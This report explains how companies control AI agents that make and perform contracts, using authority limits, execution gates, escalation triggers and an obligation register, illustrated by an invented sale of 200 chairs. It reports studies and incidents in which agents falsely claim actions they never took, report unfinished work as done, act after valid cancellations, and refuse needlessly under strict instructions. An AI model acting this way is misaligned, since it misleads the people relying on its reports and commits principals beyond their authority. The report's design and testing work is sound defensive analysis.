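# Execution gates, authority limits and escalation triggers for AI agents that perform contracts

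## What an AI agent's contractual obligation is, and the three controls on it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts through software tools. It can send an email, place an order or pay an invoice as well as write text. Companies use agents to make offers, buy and sell, and carry out work that a contract requires. These agents can also sell goods the company doesn't have, pay the wrong invoice or miss a delivery date. Companies try to prevent this with authority limits (rules on what the agent may commit the company to), execution gates (checks an action must pass before it takes effect) and escalation triggers (conditions that send a decision to a person).

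The principal is the person or company the agent acts for, and the counterparty is the other party to the contract. An obligation is an act or result that the contract requires from one of them, by a set time and to a set standard. Non-performance is a party's failure to meet an obligation, whether it does nothing, acts late, does the work badly or does something the contract forbids.

Automated contracting predates language models. In the 1990s, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, was already discussing computers that exchange orders with each other (UNCITRAL, 2025). Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, covers any computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". Both a web shop's ordering page and an AI agent fit that definition. According to the guide to the Model Law, businesses had mostly used automated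 contracting for routine, low-risk transactions and for trade under agreed frameworks, and the law's drafters expected AI to extend it to more complicated deals.

### Who owes what the agent promised

An AI agent is not normally a person in law, so it can't owe anything. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who wrote the standard American restatement of agency law. DeMott classes agentic AI as a tool that a developer creates and a user deploys. In common law, agency is a relationship between two persons in which one acts for the other and under the other's control. The one who acts is liable for losses, which assumes it has assets of its own. Software has neither assets nor legal capacity, and technical sophistication doesn't supply them. A legislature would have to grant them.

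So the contract has to bind someone other than the agent. The Model Law attributes an automated system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties agree to attribute it differently. A contract is not invalid only because no human reviewed it. A party that breaks a rule does not escape the legal consequences only because a machine carried out the act, unless the law provides otherwise. The Model Law is a template for national legislation and has no force until a state enacts it. It covers whose act it was and leaves the consequences to other law, such as the ordinary rules on damages.

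Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) conclude in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that agreements involving agents need enforcement that prevents breach in advance. They reason that a contract between people works partly because whoever breaks it may have to pay, and that making software the debtor would not by itself create this reason to perform. That seems right about the software, but the principal still faces the threat of damages and decides which controls to install.

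Following DeMott's argument, this report uses "agent" and "principal" as computing terms, without implying that the law of agency applies. DeMott gives the example of the rule that treats a principal as knowing whatever its agent knows. If that rule applied to AI, a company could be treated as knowing everything its software had processed. Some agency doctrines, especially apparent authority, may still matter when an AI agent exceeds its limits.

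### Two contracts that are easy to confuse

A company that uses an AI agent typically has one contract with the counterparty, which the agent concludes or performs, and another with the supplier of the AI system, such as a subscription or software licence. UNCITRAL's guide distinguishes between the two and covers only the first.

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses that two businesses can put into their own agreement. The draft is for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved it. Its basic rule, like UNCITRAL's, is that the party who uses the system bears the legal effects of what it does. Each party must also make its own system's settings match any parameters the contract states for the use of such systems. A setting that looks like an internal matter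 can therefore be an obligation to the counterparty.

If a fault in the supplier's model makes a delivery late, the counterparty's claim is against the principal. Whether the principal can recover its loss from the supplier depends on the supply contract, which may cap or exclude liability. The counterparty has probably never seen that contract.

The two contracts are hardest to separate when a customer "hires an agent". In Ciliberto and colleagues' worked example, a family engages a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency built the agent and runs it for its own business, so the agency is the principal and owes the trip. The family is the agency's counterparty and hasn't bought any software.

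### An example: two hundred chairs

In an invented example, a wholesaler's AI agent sells a buyer 200 chairs on 3 March at €90 each, €18,000 in all, for delivery by 31 March. If the chairs are late, the wholesaler owes damages of 1% of the price (€180) for each day of delay, up to 10% (€1,800). The wholesaler is the principal and the buyer is the counterparty.

### The parts of an obligation

Software can track obligations only if they are stated precisely. Around 2000, researchers on multiagent systems, in which many programs interact, developed a notation for stating them. They call an obligation a "commitment".

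In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) wrote a commitment as C(x, y, G, p): a debtor x owes it to a creditor y to bring about a condition p, and a context group G settles disputes and has the norms that govern the commitment. For the chairs, the context would be the law that governs the sale and the court that applies it. Singh left time out "for simplicity", but a contract with a delivery date needs it.

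*Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) adds time intervals to commitments, along with a condition that must hold before the debtor has to act. Each promised fact must either become true at some moment in its interval or stay true throughout it. Delivering chairs by 31 March is of the first kind, while a promise of confidentiality is of the second, so a single disclosure breaks it. A commitment starts as conditional, becomes active when its condition is met, and ends as fulfilled or violated. The final state can't change, so if the chairs arrive on 2 April, the commitment remains violated. A later version, in *Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2003), lets the system record a violation before the deadline if it can infer that performance has become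 impossible.

Their scheme also covers offers. A request creates a provisional commitment, which binds nobody until the would-be debtor accepts and can lapse after a set time. In the 2003 version, a commercial proposal combines a request with a promise. One side asks the other to commit to something and promises its own part if the other does.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, draw on this work for a form with six parts:

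c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

In words, x owes y the act α once the condition φ holds, within the time δ, unless a release ρ ends the obligation. The chair contract contains several such obligations. Two of them fall on the wholesaler:

| Part | Symbol | Delivery | Damages for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes | x | the wholesaler | the wholesaler |
| To whom | y | the buyer | the buyer |
| Condition that makes it due | φ | none beyond the sale itself | no delivery by the end of 31 March |
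| Act | α | deliver 200 chairs | pay €180 per day of delay, at most €1,800 |
| Release | ρ | by the buyer | by the buyer |
| Time allowed | δ | 3 to 31 March | no date set |

The buyer's duty to pay €18,000 is a further obligation, with the parties the other way round.

The debtor x in a contract is the principal, whereas in Tang and colleagues' work it is the chatbot, because they study chatbots that promise their users things like a reminder tomorrow. Fornara and Colombetti state that one cannot directly commit somebody else, but they make an exception for relationships of authority. A commercial agent works within that exception. Its messages bind the wholesaler because the law treats them as the wholesaler's own. The main question is then how far the agent's authority extends, which the principal tries to settle by setting authority limits.

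People and programs also get release wrong. Singh describes three ways a commitment can end. The debtor can discharge it by doing what it promised. The debtor can cancel it, which the governing norms may or may not permit. Or the creditor or the context can release the debtor, which counts as neither success nor failure. (Fornara and Colombetti use "cancel" for the creditor's act, so the two papers' terms don't match.) In contract law, a seller who simply announces that it won't deliver the chairs has generally broken the contract, whatever its own records then show.

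Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, give the power to release a commitment c, which they call standing, to three kinds of people: the creditor y, anyone y has named to decide on c, and anyone the operator's policy allows to release c. Rank alone doesn't confer standing, so even the creditor's own manager lacks it by default. In tests, language models often break this rule. The third group also needs adjusting for a sale, because Wei and colleagues model a workplace chat in which one policy governs everybody. In a sale between two companies, the wholesaler's own policy can't release it from an obligation to the buyer. Only the contract or the law can authorize anyone besides the buyer and the buyer's nominees to do that, so the wholesaler's head of sales can't cancel the delivery by telling the agent to forget it.

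### Limits, gates and triggers

An authority limit is a rule that sets what the agent may do, or commit the principal to, without further permission. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes such limits as fixing what the agent may do, which tools and data it may use, whom it may deal with, and when each permission applies. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) makes the idea more exact with a "delegation envelope", the set of all actions that pass all four of its tests, which cover meaning, evidence, procedure and institutional permission. The agent may act alone inside the envelope, must ask at its edge, and must escalate or abstain beyond it.

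An execution gate is a check that a proposed act must pass before it can take effect. In *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), the check takes the proposed action, the context of the task and the version of the policy in force, and returns one of three verdicts: allow, require review, or deny. If a mandatory gate fails or its result is unknown, the action does not go ahead, which engineers call failing closed. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build these systems, also describes a looser arrangement in which a person inspects the results after the agent has acted. That can work for a draft report, but it cannot serve as a gate for a sale, because once the agent has accepted an order the principal may already owe the goods.

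An escalation trigger is a stated condition that moves a decision from the agent to a person or another authority. Typical conditions are low confidence, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes or an irreversible act. Between triggers the agent works alone, without needing approval for everything it does. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) specifies that once a trigger fires, the system should suspend the agent's work, register the matter as pending, notify whoever has the authority to decide, and resume only when that authority responds. The authority may be a person, an agent with wider powers or an external approval process.

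In practice the three controls overlap, because an escalation trigger can fire at a gate. *Trust Is Not a Score* gives a medical example. A system is about to act on a list of a patient's medicines when a gate finds the list out of date. This gate only blocks the act, and the system refreshes the list and tries again without involving a person. The next gate also changes who decides, because it requires a clinician with the right credentials to make the decision.

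A limit without a gate is only an instruction. If a company writes a minimum price into its agent's prompt, the agent may still err, or a malicious email may redirect it. This weakness is easy to overlook because the agent may respect the minimum in nearly every conversation. Ciliberto and colleagues write of an agent that "text cannot make it comply", whether the text is an instruction, a policy or a deal. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* uses the term "articulated intent" for boundaries that no available mechanism can make the agent respond to.

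Triggers have the same weakness. If only an instruction to ask when unsure makes an agent escalate, the agent still decides whether a person hears about the problem. A trigger also needs someone available to respond. When a mandatory reviewer is unavailable, *Trust Is Not a Score* has the system defer or stop, which is a sensible default for a prescription. It is less suitable for a delivery due on 31 March, because time keeps running while the question sits in a queue.

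## How agents fail to do what was promised

The sale of 200 chairs can go wrong long before the delivery date. The wholesaler's agent may promise something it cannot do, or promise something possible and then never act on it. It may lose track of a promise, drop one because someone without the authority to cancel it said to, or carry one out after the buyer has cancelled. The chairs may also arrive late or damaged.

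Different facts reveal these failures at different times. A manager who waits until 31 March to check whether the chairs have arrived will learn of most of the failures too late to do anything about them.

| Failure | In the chair contract | Fact that reveals it | Earliest moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent promises what it can't do | It says a fitter will ring tomorrow, but it has no way to reach a fitter | The agent's tools and settings | When it makes the promise, or in testing before that |
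| No action follows a possible promise | It says it has booked a truck and hasn't | The log of what its tools did | The end of the same reply |
| The agent forgets | The chairs come into stock and it doesn't ship them | An obligation with no matching action | When the moment to act arrives |
| The agent drops the promise on the wrong person's word | The wholesaler's head of sales says to leave it | The list of people who may release the wholesaler | When the message comes in |
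| The agent acts after a valid release | The buyer cancels on 10 March and the chairs ship on the 20th | Whether the wholesaler still owes the delivery | Just before shipping |
| The work is late or defective | 190 chairs arrive on 2 April | The delivery record, set beside the contract | Delivery or the deadline, sometimes earlier |

### Promises the agent has no means of keeping

A chatbot that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" will often not run again until the user sends another message. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, meaning a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out. They distinguish three types:

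- In a capability failure, no tool performs the act. The agent promises to email a summary and has no email.
- In a temporal failure, the act falls at a time when the agent won't be running, and it has no scheduler to start it again.
- In an agentive failure, someone else has to act ("a colleague will call you back") and the agent can't assign work to anyone.

All of this follows from how the operator has configured the agent, so the operator can test for it without waiting for the outcome. Tang and colleagues tested for it with 293 requests that invite a promise: 93 for reminders and 50 each for monitoring something, arranging a callback, sending something later, and remembering a fact for the next conversation. They gave the requests to four open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) of 8 to 14 billion parameters, in five setups with different simulated tools. A reply failed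 if it contained an empty commitment, claimed a finished action that never happened, or made a feasible promise without the tool call needed to carry it out.

| Tools the agent had | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools (clock, calculator, document search) | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
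| Basic tools and tickets that human staff act on | 23.7% |

These failure rates are for a general assistant whose instructions didn't mention when it runs or what it remembers, which is how most companies set up their agents, according to the researchers. With no tools, the rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. Each added tool removed only the failures it addressed. For example, the scheduler nearly eliminated temporal failures, but the models still promised to send emails.

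The models also played a support agent at a fictional utility company. With no tools, failures fell to 30.6%, but promises that a colleague or a team would act rose from 1.3% of the agent's commitments to 27.3%. With a ticketing tool, none of the support agent's promises failed for this reason. A company that uses an agent to talk to customers should probably start by giving it a way to pass work to staff.

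How well the 45.9% figure applies to real use depends heavily on what people ask for. With no tools, and counting both roles, requests to remember something failed 82.0% of the time and monitoring requests 18.8%. More than half the requests came from hand-written templates, which failed most often (51.7%). The 26 requests taken from a customer-support collection failed in only 12.0% of replies. That rate is likely the better guide for a support desk, though the sample is small.

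In a sample that two people labelled by hand, about three in ten of the failures flagged by the automatic checker that scored the replies were not failures. With all such cases removed, the estimated rate with no tools was still at least 31.5%, so the problem is real in models of this size even if the headline number is too high.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did far better, failing in 4.4% of replies when it had no tools. In 81.6% of them, it either said plainly that it couldn't do the task or told the user how to arrange it themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own, so its score is less trustworthy than the others, but that alone probably doesn't explain so wide a gap.

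The test covers only what the agent can do, but keeping a promise to sell goods also depends on what the principal can do. An agent with every tool it needs can still sell chairs that its principal, a wholesaler, can't get in time. If the wholesaler has 120 chairs in its warehouse and its supplier needs six weeks to send more, it can't keep a promise made on 3 March to deliver 200 by 31 March. Checking the stock record and the supplier's lead time before accepting the order would reveal this.

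### Promises with no action behind them

An agent with the right tool still has to use it. Tang and colleagues call a promise "anchored" if the agent makes the necessary tool call in the same turn. For example, "I'll remind you at 9" is anchored if the agent also creates the reminder in that turn.

When the small models had a scheduler, they failed to make the call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one. The rate was 8.6% with a memory tool and 2.3% with a ticket tool. These figures exclude replies that mainly asked the user for a missing detail, such as the time of a reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate with a scheduler was 1.2%.

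A false claim is worse than an unanchored promise, because the user has even less reason to check. False claims were most common with memory, where 10.4% of the small models' replies said the agent had saved a preference when it had saved nothing. Llama 3.1 8B wrote to memory in 62.8% of its replies and made false claims in 2.0%. The other three small models wrote to memory in under 20% of their replies and made false claims in 10.9% to 15.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol made no false claims in 5,860 replies across all setups.

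Longer tasks give an agent more to misreport. Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies of this problem. Smyth and colleagues studied agents that report unfinished work as done, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied agents whose written reports do not match the logs of their actions. Finding these errors requires reviewing the whole task afterwards, whereas a false "reminder set" can be detected as soon as the reply ends.

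Agents have behaved similarly in simulated and real businesses. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the agent in its vending-machine simulation promised customers refunds and never issued them. Andon Labs then put an agent called Luna in charge of a real shop, Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an incident entry that draws on NBC News, lists false statements by Luna about its own actions. Broken refund promises are easy to catch because a program can check whether each promise has a matching payment.

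The anchoring test checks only whether the agent called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong month passes. This gap matters for contracts, and a company testing its own agent would also want to check the date, amount and recipient.

### Three fixes and what they cost

Tang and colleagues counted needless refusals as well as failures, because an agent could avoid making empty promises by refusing every request. A refusal is needless if the agent's tools could have served the request.

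Researchers tried three fixes. The first adds a few factual sentences to the agent's instructions, such as "You cannot act between messages or after this conversation ends." The second adds orders telling the agent to call the named tool immediately and never to promise a later action it hasn't scheduled. The third runs a checker on each finished reply and has the same model rewrite any reply that fails.

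| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| State the facts | −20.9 points | −0.1 points | +1.9 points |
| Give orders | −40.6 points | −4.4 points | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 points | −12.5 points | +0.8 points |

Stating the facts has almost no downside and works well for an agent with no tools. It doesn't help an agent with a scheduler, because telling the model that it can't act overnight doesn't get it to create the reminder. Giving orders more than doubled needless refusals. Checking and rewriting replies looks like the best of the three, although it requires an extra pass over every reply and raised needless refusals by 5.0 points in the memory setup.

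None of the fixes reliably made the models use the tools they had. The rewrite corrects what the agent tells the user but doesn't change what it does. That's a decent result for a reminder, since a user who knows that no reminder exists can set one. It helps less with a contract. If the agent admits that it hasn't booked a truck, the buyer is better informed, but the wholesaler still owes 200 chairs and has no truck to deliver them.

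### Forgotten promises

To test what happens between a promise and the moment to act on it, Wei and colleagues placed an assistant in a simulated company chat with scripted coworkers. One coworker asks the assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as order 12 monitor arms when the supplier's quote comes in, and the assistant agrees. Other coworkers chat and ask it small questions. Then an automated message announces that the quote has arrived.

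In the simplest version, nobody cancels anything, and the assistant only has to do what it said it would do. Llama 3.1 8B failed in 64% of runs, GPT-6 Luna in 36%, Qwen3.8-27B in 31%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%, and Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B in 8%.

Some of these failures came from missing information rather than forgetting. One task was to post an announcement, but the request left out the text. GPT-6.1 Sol mostly asked for the text, got a scripted reply that didn't include it, and never posted the announcement. Without that task, the failure rate falls to zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, 20% for Qwen3.8-27B and 57% for Llama.

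The wait lasted either one step or twenty. Llama did badly at both lengths. Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise more often after the long wait (39%, against 22% after the short one), while GPT-6 Luna dropped it less often (28% against 44%). So a longer wait isn't always worse, at least over twenty chat messages, but the wait in the chair contract is four weeks. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 benchmarks on delayed tasks, PM-Bench by Liu and Gabriel and TriggerBench by Zhang and colleagues, as evidence that agents fail to act on delayed intentions.

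Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told Luna, an AI agent, to open a shop called Andon Market for under $100,000 and make a profit. Luna chose the stock and hired two people but didn't schedule anyone for the opening weekend, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). It contacted its new employees, and one came in at the last minute. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written and forgotten, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

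In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's voice, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day on pricing, orders and schedules, mostly without human input. It asks "the Board" for help when it meets broken tools, missing capabilities or strategic uncertainties. Forgetting isn't on that list and would be hard to add. An agent that has lost track of a shift has nothing to prompt it to ask for help, so something outside the agent has to detect that the shift is empty.

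### Promises dropped on the wrong person's word

Most of the experiment by Wei and colleagues concerns cancellation. They wrote fifteen cases in which the assistant promises something to a colleague (the requester) and somebody then tries to call it off. Only the requester, or a person the requester has named, has the power to cancel.

| What happens after the promise | Cases | Right response |
|---|---|---|
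| Nobody cancels | 1 | Do it |
| The requester cancels, directly or with a hint | 2 | Drop it |
| A person the requester named cancels, directly or with a hint | 2 | Drop it and tell the requester |
| The requester's manager cancels, directly or with a hint | 2 | Do it |
| Another colleague cancels, directly or with a hint | 2 | Do it |
| A bot posts a cancellation | 1 | Do it |
| The manager or a colleague reports that the requester has cancelled | 2 | Ask the requester |
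| A colleague claims that the task is impossible, truly or falsely | 2 | Check the claim |
| The requester cancels, then a colleague says to go ahead after all | 1 | Leave it dropped |

Varying the task, the wording and the length of the wait gave 1,440 episodes, and the published results use 1,080 of them. In half of the episodes, the assistant's instructions said that a request belongs to the person who made it, that a manager has no automatic power over it, and that the assistant should check a cancellation from anyone else with the requester. In the other half, the instructions didn't say who may cancel. It is unclear whether a manager may cancel in those episodes, so the error rates exclude the manager's own cancellations there.

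The table shows the two main errors. "Wrongly dropped" means the assistant abandoned the promise without asking the requester, after a message from someone with no power to cancel. "Wrongly carried out" means it acted after a valid cancellation.

| Model | Wrongly dropped, no policy | Wrongly dropped, with policy | Wrongly carried out, no policy | Wrongly carried out, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
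| Qwen3.5-9B | 18% | 13% | 67% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 19% | 5% | 53% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 56% | 32% | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 21% | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 58% | 24% | 21% | 49% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Direct instructions were especially likely to make agents drop a promise. With no policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89% of runs after an ordinary colleague told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. When the manager gave the instruction, the figures were 97% and 100%. GPT-6.1 Sol was much more careful when a colleague only hinted that the task was unnecessary, checking with the requester in 92% of runs. It usually dropped the promise if the hint came from the manager.

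The "wrongly dropped" rates include promises that the model would have forgotten anyway. Ordinary forgetting explains all of Llama's rate, since Llama drops promises about as often when nobody has cancelled, but only part of the larger models' rates. Subtracting ordinary forgetting and leaving out the announcement with the missing text gives rates of 42% for Qwen3.8-27B and 27% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The one-paragraph policy helped these two models a lot. It seems they could follow the conversation and lacked only the rule. A wholesaler could write the same rule into its agent's instructions, naming the buyer's authorized contacts. The rule would need to explicitly cover the wholesaler's own managers, because an agent will otherwise tend to treat an instruction from the head of sales as final.

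### Promises carried out after a valid release

The smaller models had the opposite problem. When the requester cancelled directly, Qwen3.5-9B still went ahead in 69% of runs. It typically acknowledged the cancellation with a message like "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday", then booked the room a few turns later when the condition came true.

In the chair sale, this error would send a truckload of furniture to a buyer who had cancelled the order with the wholesaler's consent. The written policy barely helps, because the error comes from losing track of the cancellation, not from confusion about who may cancel. With the policy, GPT-6 Luna's error rate even rose from 21% to 49%.

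Letting the model reason at length cut the failure rate from 67% to 33% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 9% for Gemma. Without the policy, however, the extra reasoning made both models drop more promises on the word of someone who had no authority to cancel them. Longer reasoning, like a larger model, seems to help the agent remember the conversation but not recognize who can cancel a promise.

In one of the fifteen cases, the requester cancels and an uninvolved colleague then says to go ahead after all. With no policy, five of the six models acted on the colleague's word in 67% to 100% of runs, often without waiting for the original condition to be met. The sixth, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 8%. An unauthorized revival can cost as much as the unauthorized cancellations companies tend to worry about, because the wholesaler may pay to ship goods that nobody has to accept.

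These percentages may not hold outside the tests. The colleagues follow a script, only the requester answers questions, and everybody writes in English. The researchers supplied the assistant's promise word for word. Nobody in the chat is trying to cheat, whereas a counterparty may have a reason to. An episode lasts at most 29 steps. The two studies also share some researchers, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other. However, a program decided whether the assistant had carried out the task by checking for the right tool call with the right details, so those results don't depend on another model's judgment. The pattern across models also held when the researchers reran two of them with reworded instructions. The finding that there are two separate errors with separate remedies probably applies to businesses better than any particular rate does.

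### Late and defective work

Neither study measures lateness or quality. Unlike most commercial work, their tasks are single actions, such as booking a room, which the agent either does or doesn't do.

At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April 2026, an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, is the manager and human baristas make the coffee (Associated Press, *The barista is human*, 2026). Mona arranged contracts with bakeries, but on some days ordered far too much bread and on others ordered none, so the café had no sandwiches (PC Gamer, *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop*). *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and later 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for its fresh sandwiches.

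The egg order would pass every check described so far. The agent had the means to place it, placed it, and presumably reported it correctly. Only someone who knew there was no stove could see the mistake, and the staff knew. The café didn't break a contract with its egg supplier by ordering eggs it couldn't cook. But if it had promised a customer 50 egg sandwiches for Friday, the same mistake would have led to non-performance.

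An agent's own records usually don't show that its work was defective. Its log may show that it told the warehouse to send 200 chairs, but only the delivery note or the buyer's complaint shows that 190 arrived. Lateness is easier to detect, because a program can compare the delivery date with the deadline. It can often do so before the deadline passes, for example when the carrier gives a delivery date that is too late.

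### What an obligation register has to contain

The facts in the table at the start of this section would fit in a small database called an obligation register, which is kept outside the conversation and records what each party owes, to whom, by when, and whether the obligation is still outstanding. Further tests by Wei and colleagues show which entries matter. The researchers left the full policy out of the assistant's instructions and gave it one extra piece of information at a time.

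The researchers first tried a one-sentence principle that only the person who received a promise, or someone that person names, can release the assistant from it. Wrongful drops fell from 64% to 37% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but the smaller models carried out about as many cancelled promises as before. The researchers then tried a note of the promise and the person to whom the assistant owed it. Wrongful drops fell further, to 10% for Qwen3.8-27B and zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, but several models carried out more cancelled promises than they had with no help. Gemma's rate rose from 53% to 74%, probably because the note still listed the promise as open after the requester had cancelled it, and the model acted on the note. When the researchers added a line recording any valid release, Gemma's rate fell to 32% and GPT-6 Luna's fell from 37% to 3%. A register that lists obligations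 without updating their status can therefore make an agent more likely to carry out cancelled ones.

The researchers, who knew the truth, supplied those notes. In a more realistic test, the assistant kept its own ledger of promises, which it saw again after every message. For each promise, the assistant recorded whom it had promised and whether the promise was open, released, done or on hold. The table shows the share of episodes each model handled correctly, which included telling the requester when the case called for it. GPT-6.1 Sol didn't take part because it never carried out a cancelled promise in the main test.

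| Model | Neither | Policy only | Ledger only | Policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |

GPT-6 Luna's rise from 49% to 83% is the only improvement over the policy alone that is clearly larger than statistical noise. The ledger without the policy did little to improve overall accuracy. It almost stopped the assistant from carrying out cancelled promises (Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 67% to 6%), but the models also recorded cancellations from people who had no authority to cancel, and then acted on those records. After subtracting ordinary forgetting, Gemma's rate of wrongly dropped promises rose from 11% to 55%.

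So a register needs a status for each obligation and a rule about who may change that status. A contract also needs deadlines, proof and a standard of performance, none of which the chat experiment needed. Here are two entries from the chair contract as they would stand on 3 March, just after the sale.

| Field | Delivery | Damages for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes | The wholesaler | The wholesaler |
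| To whom | The buyer | The buyer |
| Act | Deliver 200 chairs | Pay €180 per day of delay, at most €1,800 |
| Standard | The agreed model, undamaged | The full amount |
| Condition | None beyond the sale | No delivery by the end of 31 March |
| Deadline | 31 March | No date set |
| Who may release | The buyer or someone the buyer has named | The buyer or someone the buyer has named |
| Means | Chairs reserved in stock, truck not yet booked | Payment through the accounts department |
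| Proof of performance | Delivery note signed by the buyer | Bank confirmation |
| State | Due | Conditional |
| Last change | 3 March, sale agreed | 3 March, sale agreed |

The agent has to fill in the "means" field before it commits the wholesaler, which helps prevent promises it has no way to keep. The field also shows what is still unfinished, in this case the truck. The proof of completion comes from outside the agent because the agent's own report may be false.

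An obligation can be in one of five states: conditional, due, performed, released or breached. "Due" corresponds to Fornara and Colombetti's "active" and means that the debtor must perform within the time allowed. The creditor can also release an obligation that is still conditional. The ledger in the experiment had an "on hold" status, which is useful in a chat but risky here, because the wholesaler's agent can't extend a delivery deadline by putting the delivery on hold. Any record that somebody is looking into a problem should go in a separate note, and the state should stay "due".

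Suppose no chairs have arrived by midnight on 31 March. The register marks the delivery as breached and the damages as due. Unless the buyer ends the contract, the wholesaler normally still has to deliver, so the register should open a new entry for the late delivery, due immediately. If it treated the delivery as closed instead, the agent would stop working on it while the damages grew by €180 a day. If the chairs arrive on 2 April, two days late, the wholesaler owes €360, and the register marks the new entry as performed but leaves the original as breached.

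Agents can already help fill in a register. When Andon Labs sent Mona the lease for the café, the agent turned it into a prioritized task list that included the deadline for a $13,000 deposit, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A shared record matters more when several agents divide the work. Andon Labs' businesses have a lead agent, with others under it for procurement, customer messages and logistics (Fortune, 2026). If the customer agent promises a delivery date, the logistics agent has to learn of it.

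It is less clear that an agent should be allowed to mark an obligation as released. Even with the policy in its instructions, Llama recorded a release in 68% of the cases where the speaker had no power to give one, and Qwen3.5-9B in 46%. GPT-6 Luna never did. With a weaker model, it would be safer to have an ordinary program compare the sender with the names in the "who may release" field. That program can establish that a message came from the buyer's purchasing manager, but it can't determine whether "looks like we won't need the chairs after all" is a cancellation or a passing thought. The agent should ask the buyer about a message like that before anyone changes the entry.

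## Authority limits: what the agent may commit its principal to

A company that tells its sales agent not to take orders above €20,000 has set one authority limit. The agent could still promise delivery tomorrow, accept unlimited liability for late goods or take forty orders of €19,000 in one afternoon. Authority has several dimensions, and an act has to stay within the limits on all of them.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists such dimensions for agents that trade on financial markets. They include the accounts and instruments the agent may use, its financial and risk limits, its power to delegate, and the trading sessions in which it may act. For purchasing, the Institute for Supply Management recommends in ISM's *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) that companies encode spending limits, approved suppliers and rules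 on substitute goods before automated buying begins. The wholesaler that sells the 200 chairs might set these limits on its own agent:

| Dimension | Limit on the wholesaler's agent | The chair sale |
|---|---|---|
| Value per order | €20,000 | €18,000 |
| Total open commitments | €60,000 | €56,000, including this order |
| Counterparties | Business customers who have passed a credit check | The buyer passed in January |
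| Clauses | Standard terms, with damages for delay of at most 10% of the price | 1% a day, up to 10% |
| Dates and service levels | Only dates that stock and transport allow | 200 chairs from stock by 31 March |
| Duration | Contracts of up to 90 days; the authority itself ends on 30 June | 28 days |
| Sub-agents | The logistics agent may book transport, up to €1,000 per order | One truck, €600 |

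The right limit per order depends on how large a mistake the wholesaler can absorb and how many orders its staff can review. The wholesaler can estimate the number of reviews from last year's orders. If 5% of them exceeded €20,000, a limit set there would send staff about one order in twenty, whereas a limit of €5,000 might send them half. Limits can also depend on each other. For example, the limit per order might be €2,000 for a new customer until it has paid its first invoice.

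The agent has to compare the value of the whole commitment with its limit. A three-year subscription at €900 a month costs €32,400, and an agent that compares only the monthly fee will accept it.

Authority needs an end date too. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci warns that grants without one accumulate and remain in force after the reasons for them have gone. An end date only shortens how long an outdated grant can do harm, so if the wholesaler stops selling chairs in April, it should withdraw the authority then and not wait for 30 June.

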